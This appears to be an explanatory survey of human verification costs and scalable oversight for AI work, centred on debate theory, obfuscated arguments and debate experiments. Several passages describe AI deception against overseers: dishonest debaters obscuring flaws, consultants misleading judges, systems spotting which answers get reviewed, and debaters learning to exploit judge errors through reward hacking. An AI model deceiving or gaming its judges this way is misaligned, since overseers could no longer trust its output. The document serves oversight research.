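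If a person and an AI can share only whole solutions, knowing about the ground is no use to someone who can't also do the calculations. Wages can then rise when AI improves at what it used to do badly, possibly because machines finish more problems alone and the same amount of human help supports more work. Whether the two can share partial solutions or only whole ones, wages rise when AI improves at what it already does better than people.

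The effort that explanation takes helps determine which case applies, although this link is an inference. To combine partial solutions, either the engineer has to describe the ground in a form the system can use, or the system has to explain its calculations well enough for the engineer to finish the job. Easier explanation makes people more useful to an AI system with uneven abilities, but it also puts their wages more at risk as the system gains the abilities it lacks.

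### Work that people can't afford to check

In these hierarchies, people can always tell whether a problem has been solved. Catalini and colleagues are concerned with cases where people can't. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can practically check the "measurability gap", and use it to divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
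|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code may have spread first because people can check their output quickly. A person can judge a picture in seconds. A design for a power grid might be just as easy to generate but take months to check, which would put it in the runaway risk zone.

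Invented figures can illustrate how the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow. Suppose people can check everything that agents produce this year. If agents' output then grows tenfold each year while the amount people can check only doubles, people will be able to check 20% of it next year and 4% the year after. The amount of verified work would still have quadrupled in those two years. Limited verification therefore needn't stop growth, but it would keep verified output far below what agents could produce. Firms would be strongly tempted to use the unchecked 96%, especially if they kept the profits while others were harmed by the mistakes.

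Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of skilled reviewers to shrink. Experts learn their trade partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work. Existing experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. Both effects would take years to appear in full, and better training could offset them. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could let people practise on simulated cases and become experts sooner.

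Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to keep widening because human time and experience limit verification, and because people often have to wait to see how a decision turns out. But these limits apply to each item a person has to check, so verification could become cheaper too if AI can reduce how much people have to check.

### Letting machines do the checking

AI already does some kinds of checking almost as consistently as people. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare results in GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. For formal proofs, a computer can check every step without human judgement. *Managing Verification Debt* says that the time needed to evaluate work has no fixed ratio to the time needed to generate it, because evaluation depends on how new the work is, what evidence is available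 and how much the reviewer knows. More capable models can help with review, but they may also produce more material to review and lead researchers into fields they know less well.

Catalini and colleagues object that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so one system's approval of another's work creates false confidence. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement, likewise argues that agreement between AI models isn't independent verification. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched.

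When one AI system checks another's work, the reliability of the result depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose one system gets 10% of its answers wrong and a second catches nine out of ten of those errors. Only 1% of the answers will then contain an uncaught error. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the second will miss all of those. Even if it still catches nine out of ten of the others, 5.5% of the answers will contain an uncaught error. The second system still removes nearly half of the errors, but anyone who assumed that the two systems' errors were independent would underestimate the remaining error rate by a factor of more than five.

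People can estimate the error rate among answers the second system has approved by carefully reviewing a random sample. If about 5% of 400 sampled answers are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The sample doesn't need to be larger for ten million answers than for ten thousand. So for routine work, the hours people spend checking don't have to grow with the amount of work, which is the best reason to doubt that the gap must keep widening.

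Sampling is much less useful for catching rare, disastrous errors. If one answer in 10,000 would cause serious harm, a sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of including a harmful answer. Sampling also fails if the work changes afterwards, or if a system can identify which answers people will review. And reviewers must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which scalable oversight is meant to make possible.

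### How researchers spend their time

AI companies delegate more of their own research to agents every month, so they should be among the first to run short of human attention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, without anyone stepping in, agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

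At these rates, the break-even rule sets the most time a researcher could spend specifying and reviewing work before delegation stopped saving time. The table shows this limit for example tasks of three and six hours.

| Task | Success rate in March | Time available in March | Success rate in October | Time available in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 23% | 41 minutes | 46% | 83 minutes |
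| 6 hours | 13% | 47 minutes | 35% | 126 minutes |

Tasks that used to be a waste of time to delegate may now be worth delegating. But researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. A partly finished result also has some value, which the table doesn't include.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A researcher delegating a three-hour monitoring task could spend well over two hours specifying and reviewing the work and still save time on average, but the limit for a three-hour coding task would be 45 minutes.

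OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who did nothing but review for eight hours would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent runtime. That may be plenty if the agent spent the hour waiting for a test to finish but far too little if it was redesigning a model, so runtime alone is a poor measure of how much there is to read. Researchers complained about "AI slop" in interviews, but they clearly found the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

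In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI found that people steer delegated work as well as writing requests and reviewing results. Over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The break-even rule has no separate term for this steering, so it makes long tasks seem to take less human time to delegate than they do. OpenAI also predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

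Agents have also replaced some of the explaining that people did at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. In Garicano's terms, machines took over from human helpers and freed them for other work.

It is unclear whether human attention is already slowing AI research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the amount of code changed per OpenAI researcher has risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This could be because people can no longer keep up with what agents produce, but experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI lists as another limit.

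Evidence from Anthropic, however, suggests that human review is not yet a tight limit. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Such a large speed-up would be surprising if human review were already a tight limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck so far that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and clearly defined tasks are usually the easiest to specify and check.

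In other sciences, the ability to generate ideas also seems to be improving faster than the ability to test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of research, finds that agents can often produce a piece of research before the field has a reliable way to judge it.

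Testing can be slow even when the work is easy to explain. A biologist may fully understand a hypothesis and still have to wait for laboratory equipment or for cells to grow.

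## How debate cuts the amount a human judge must read

A person with ten minutes can't review a plan that an AI system spent weeks computing, but might be able to settle one disagreement about it. Debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, relies on this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

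Both debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The traveller would have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate should continue until neither side can change the traveller's mind. By then the traveller has followed one line of argument to a fact that is easy to check, without comparing the beaches, prices and weather of every destination.

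A complete justification would cover every possible point and every reply to it. If a debate has six statements and ten options for each, there are a million possible debates, but the judge reads only one. That debate is good evidence only if both debaters argue well. Similarly, a novice can see who won a game of Go by counting the score, but the result is weak evidence about the best opening move unless both players were strong.

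Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show where this holds. They expect people to judge only some of the training debates, because a model can learn to predict their verdicts on the rest. Once trained, the system can answer questions without a debate.

### Finding the disputed step

Irving and colleagues show how debate can reduce a huge calculation to a small check. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below about a billion (2³⁰). Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 30 splits a single number is left. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that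 number is prime.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict, provided the honest debater argues as well as possible. A bit is a single 0 or 1, taken from the question or from anything the debaters wrote. The debaters can write as much as they like, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

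Their main technique, cross-examination, treats a computation as a circuit, which is a network of simple steps that each combine two bits into one. For example, a step might output 1 only if both inputs are 1.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step, ending with her answer.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up Alice's result for the step and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows.

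If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation. If Alice is honest, any step that Bob names will pass the judge's check.

Ten bits are enough to number 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different steps. In general, picking out one step from a circuit of size s takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads three more for Alice's result and its two inputs, so the total is at most

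**log₂(s) + 3**

| Steps in the computation | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| About a thousand (2¹⁰) | 13 |
| About a million (2²⁰) | 23 |
| About a billion (2³⁰) | 33 |
| About a trillion (2⁴⁰) | 43 |

Making the computation a thousand times longer adds only ten bits to what the judge reads. In the last case, Alice has to write out a trillion results and Bob has to check them, but that takes machine time rather than human time.

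According to the paper's main theorem, the amount the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. A computer with unlimited time could solve these problems using limited memory and a limited list of hints that is the same for all questions of a given length. Both the memory and the list can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

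Irving and colleagues had shown that debate could in principle settle such problems, but their judge might have to read the whole debate. The newer proof applies cross-examination to the judging as well. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake.

A judge can't do much better than this. Someone who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2ᵏ possible places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 bits are enough for such a question however complex the problem is, but that is only the minimum, and their own formula allows for 43 if the computation takes a trillion steps.

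### What a bit costs a person

Thirty-three bits are about as much data as four letters of ordinary computer text, but the time needed to check them depends on what they mean. Anyone can check in seconds that a step combining 1 and 0 should give 0, but it can take an expert hours to decide whether a medical study has a serious flaw, even though the verdict is also a single bit.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a form of cross-examination measured in human judgements instead of bits. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes a plan to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws and combine the rest. Alice follows the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of what an expert would say about each study. Bob points to one step, and a person judges only that step. If there were 400 studies and each took two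 hours to assess, the human work would fall from 800 hours to two.

If experts disagree about whether a flaw is clear, Alice predicts how likely an expert is to call the study flawed. Testing her prediction takes several judgements.

This method comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). It also lets the honest debater win with little more computing than it would take to carry out the plan, even if the dishonest debater uses far more.

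But the method works only if Alice can write her whole argument in steps that a person can judge. That version may be far longer than her original reasoning. If her reasoning took 100,000 steps and the readable version took the square of that, she would have to write ten billion steps.

Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but can much less often write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Some of what experts know is tacit, and an argument that avoids specialised concepts can become much longer.

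A human judge's reasoning is also hard to cross-examine. The PSPACE/poly theorem assumes everyone knows exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, but nobody can write down a person's judgement as a circuit.

Judges make mistakes too. If each verdict rests on a single check and the judge gets 5% of those checks wrong, 5% of the verdicts will be wrong. In training, one wrong verdict can lead to several mistakes by the debaters. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn from the verdicts what the judge will accept. They prove that for some problems, a learner who would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge will make at least roughly d × k mistakes if the judge gets k verdicts wrong. With d = 10, five wrong verdicts could lead to around 50 mistakes. These are worst cases, and real problems may lead to fewer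 mistakes.

A judge who reaches a correct verdict still learns little about the rest of the work. The verdict may be enough for what Dewatripont and Tirole call supervisory use, such as approving a code change, but not for executive use, such as maintaining the code.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination also fails if Bob can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

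A simplified example uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. Alice claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take an impractical amount of computing.

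The trick works because Alice can divide the problem into parts as the debate goes on, without writing out the details of each part. If she had to write out a separate division for every possible factor, she could never finish. The same shortcut kept the debate about counting primes brief. There, too, Bob needed to know which half Alice had counted wrongly.

A judge can't safely reject a long argument just because someone says it contains a mistake. An honest argument can also run to 1,000 steps and depend on every one, and a dishonest opponent can claim there must be a mistake somewhere without being able to find it. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a long argument and an objector who can't identify the error, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

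Checking steps at random saves the judge little reading. If exactly one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, the judge must check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They conclude that people can rely on debate only when an argument is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions don't have arguments like that.

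### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

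Alice gains points if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains more the further off it is. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. Bob has to keep his estimates consistent from one round to the next.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, and neither debater can tell which part is wrong. Bob can say that exactly one of the four is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. If the same thing happens in every round, then after five rounds there are 1,024 small claims that Alice might have reached, and Bob gives each about a 99.9% chance of being true. The one she ends up with is probably true, but then Bob's estimate was off by only about 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

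This rule can also hurt an honest prover. Suppose Alice's argument is correct but depends on 1,000 separate claims. Bob can lower the probability of each claim by 0.1 percentage points and say that the whole argument is probably wrong. Alice can show only that each of his estimates is slightly too low.

The method therefore needs a stability condition. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most

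**ρ × ε**

A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies support it. Ten of the 40 would have to be overturned to remove the majority. This gives ρ = 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. If an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could leave the conclusion with no support.

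Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument if the prover can correctly answer all of its parts. They also prove that a dishonest prover gains little on average against an estimator with enough extra computing power, even with an unstable argument. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments along with the wrong ones. It will probably reject long mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can invalidate them, and the paper suggests having a computer check those separately.

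These guarantees have limits. The estimator's effort rises steeply with the number of parts in each split. The main term in the formula is q × 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 128 for two parts but more than ten billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. The procedure it uses to construct that strategy requires knowing the true answers in advance, so the estimator would have to learn one some other way in training.

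Training can also take a lot of human time. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is roughly ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, that is about 1,000 debates. If the opponent had to find a flaw by guessing among four parts in each round, it would be about a million. The new method needs far fewer debates, but each of the 1,000 still ends with a judgement by a person or by a model trained to predict human judgements.

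The theory is also still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently.

### When people carry out checks wrongly

Most of these results assume that a judge who looks at the right step will judge it correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption and study a simpler arrangement in which one AI system makes a claim and a person questions it. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failed check. This arrangement resembles consultancy, the method debate is compared with, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge.

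Suppose each check, if done properly, would let a false claim pass with probability q, and the person does it properly with probability c. In the worst case, a badly done check always passes. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

**1 − c × (1 − q)**

Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that a false claim passes every check. The person keeps checking until this chance falls below a limit set in advance. The calculation holds even if the AI system adapts its answers to earlier questions.

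More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. The table shows this for checks that each have a 50% chance of exposing a false claim when done properly. It assumes that the AI system always answers adequately and that the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim.

| Chance the person does a check properly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
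|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

A small drop in the reviewer's reliability hardly changes the number of checks, but it greatly weakens the guarantee for true claims. A reviewer could repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim, but this would take more time and require a new calculation.

Smaller checks help because people do them more reliably. Zhang and colleagues show that a series of small checks can meet both error targets when one large check with the same total effort would not. But each small check must have a good chance of exposing an error. Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random finds the problem only one time in 20. Even a perfect reviewer would need 59 random checks to meet the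 5% limit, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements once.

Debate can avoid this waste because the opponent tells the judge where to look. If the opponent can't find the problem either, the judge is back to searching at random.

Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the reviewer in their simulations, so their results don't measure how reliable people are at such checks.

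### Why goals take longer to convey than answers take to check

Debate can make it cheap to check an answer once people have said what they want. Saying what they want may be much more expensive. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, analyses how much N parties, including people and AI systems, must communicate to reach agreement on M objectives. They agree on an objective when their estimates of its value differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

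**M × N² × log₂(1/ε) bits**

This holds even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

M is the number of objectives. If one objective could have any of 100 values, identifying the right one takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Three unrelated objectives have a million possible combinations, so they take about 20 bits, and 1,000 take about 6,600. The N² factor is less certain because the proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) adds up the communication between every pair of parties, and one message could inform several of them at once. For one person and one AI system, M matters far more than N².

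Making a computation a million times longer adds only about 20 bits to what the judge reads in cross-examination. The judge needs only one yes-or-no answer, the debaters can point to the single step that decides it, and everyone already agrees on what makes a step correct. But conveying a million times as many unrelated objectives takes a million times as many bits, because no single step can reveal them all.

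A short paragraph could hold 6,600 bits, so the main burden is deciding what they should be. If a utility's managers spent five minutes on each of 1,000 choices, such as how much more they would pay to keep pylons away from a village, they would need about 83 hours. An AI system can help them think through a choice, but it can't prove to them what they want.

Agreement can take much more communication when the parties start with different beliefs about the world. Nayebi proves that, for one broad class of methods, the bits needed for each objective also grow in proportion to the number of situations the parties need to distinguish. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion situations. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

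Debate therefore reduces some explanation costs much more than others. In the earlier utility example, if debate eliminated the entire $44,000 cost of studying and checking without letting more errors through, the net gain would rise from $24,000 to $68,000. Specifying the job would still cost $16,000, the largest remaining cost.

Nayebi's bound is for the worst case, but real goals are often related. Someone who wants a reliable electricity supply in winter almost certainly wants one in summer too. Language models also learn from human writing a great deal about what people want, so nobody has to explain most of it again. People would still have to explain whatever is particular to the job, such as an unwritten promise the utility made to a farmer.

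## What debate experiments have found

In the theorems about debate, the judge's effort is the number of bits they must read to check one disputed step. In experiments, judges usually read the whole debate in ordinary prose and then choose the answer they believe. Their effort can be measured by the length of the debate and the time they spend on it. Most experiments report some measure of length, but few report the time.

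### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Parrish and colleagues found in two 2022 experiments that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers to hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

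In the comparison condition, consultancy, a lone expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In both conditions, the judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Who argued | Method | Sessions | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
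| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

Debates between people took about a third fewer rounds than consultancies, but each round contained more text. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average length of a round gives about 3,600 characters of argument per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so debate reduced the reading by only about a tenth.

The saving looks much larger when a session is compared with the story itself. Michael and colleagues report length in rounds and characters, not minutes, but at average reading speed a typical session of 1,000 words would take about four minutes to read and the story about 21. The saving came with somewhat lower accuracy. Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimate that even someone who knew the story would have answered only about 92.5% correctly.

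Judges also received a score that rose with the probability they gave to the right answer and fell slightly with each extra round, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. A judge who said "50–50" at the start and stopped would have outscored the average judge in every condition except debates between people. Stopping too soon was also a problem. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

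Debate beat consultancy because human consultants were skilled at lying. When they defended the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so the GPT-4 results are weak evidence about more persuasive models.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid a story from the judge, but used language models of different strengths as the experts. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, even when the consultants were wrong, so the judges' accuracy fell.

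### Missing facts and missing ability

Hiding a story from the judge is a poor way to simulate debaters who reason better than the judge, because a single quotation can supply the missing information. The judge is as able as the debaters and understands the passage once it is quoted. By contrast, an engineer who can't follow an AI system's calculations may have every line of them and still be unable to find the mistake. Hiding a text therefore tests whether debate reduces the searching people have to do, but hardly tests whether it makes difficult reasoning easier to absorb or check.

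*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence. Saving people a search can still be valuable. A manager who could understand any of 10,000 maintenance records, but has no time to read them all, is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the text.

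*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were language models, usually weaker than the debaters. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

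The same paper also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This makes a big difference to the comparison, because a judge who always agrees with such a consultant will be right as often as the consultant is, without checking anything. If the experimenter instead makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, the same judge will be right half the time.

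### Six hundred words from a stronger model

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds and were told to use at most 100 words per turn. The judge read about 600 words at most, which takes two and a half minutes at average speed. The main results don't include judging times.

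Five experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the main comparison uses two smaller groups. In the consultancy group, one copy of the model defended a statement the researchers had assigned, and the judge could ask it questions.

| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |

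After reading a debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, which is a bad result for a supervisor.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low enough that 92 people guessing at random would match or beat it about one time in eleven. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead, but that final lead could be due to chance. Accuracy after the debate was higher, at 61.3%, in a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the question in groups.

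*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern when people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who began with mainstream views, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. So a single persuasive adviser can make people's judgments less accurate, and adding an opponent seems to prevent this.

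Carro and colleagues also tried spending more human time on each question. They grouped people who had read the same debate into threes after the fact and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident people. The groups were right 65.3% of the time but required three times as much reading. Discussion didn't help in another experiment, where people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

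Relying on the same judges only when they are sure would take fewer resources. Of those who were at least 85% confident after reading, 75% were right. But they made only about 28% of the judgments, and someone would still have to settle the rest.

These questions are closer to real oversight than questions about a hidden story, because the debaters had only their general knowledge. But they still test knowledge more than reasoning. Most people could probably understand the true statement about supersonic flights and confirm it with a short search. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task has a simple structure and may not represent long chains of reasoning.

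### When the model is usually right

People usually consult an AI system because it is right more often than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that reproduced this situation and recorded how long participants took. The model was 75% accurate, and participants knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and few participants knew these subjects.

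In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Everyone could question the model freely, and half also read its arguments for both answers beforehand, in effect a one-round debate. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question. Those who read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, but the study's planned tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments. The model alone got 75% right, more than either group.

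The arguments did help in the cases a supervisor cares about most, those where GPT-3.5 was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, though. Many participants who overruled a wrong answer had got the model to contradict itself, which a more consistent model would not do.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions they might look into, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%.

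The participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total, and they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without reading it. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in the group offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms three minor claims in an answer may trust its conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a fourth claim.

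Poor assistance is another possible reason for the result. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. Ten other people worked without AI help and averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. Research skill and the lack of a preconceived answer may therefore matter more than any of the aids tested.

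Neither study tested a full debate, and both used models that are now old. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't such a test, because their consultant had to defend the statement it was assigned instead of choosing one.

### Models in place of human judges

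Developers could avoid most of the human reading by having a weaker model they trust judge the debates. This works for some models and fails for others. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate.

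Elasky and colleagues investigated what makes debate succeed or fail. In their version, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution to the judge without a critic, which is a form of open consultancy.

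The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's success alone | Judge's success alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
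| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

In all three successful pairs, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the gains, because the first two pairs have almost the same gap but only one of them benefited.

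Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the critic's opinion, treating the argument as a cue for its verdict.

When debate did help, one criticism was enough. Letting both sides reply to each other left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. If this holds for human judges, which the experiment didn't test, they could skip the later rounds. But with simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

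### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

All the debaters so far followed instructions, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training is a harder test because a model rewarded for winning will learn to do whatever wins. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model learns to cause them, which is an example of reward hacking.

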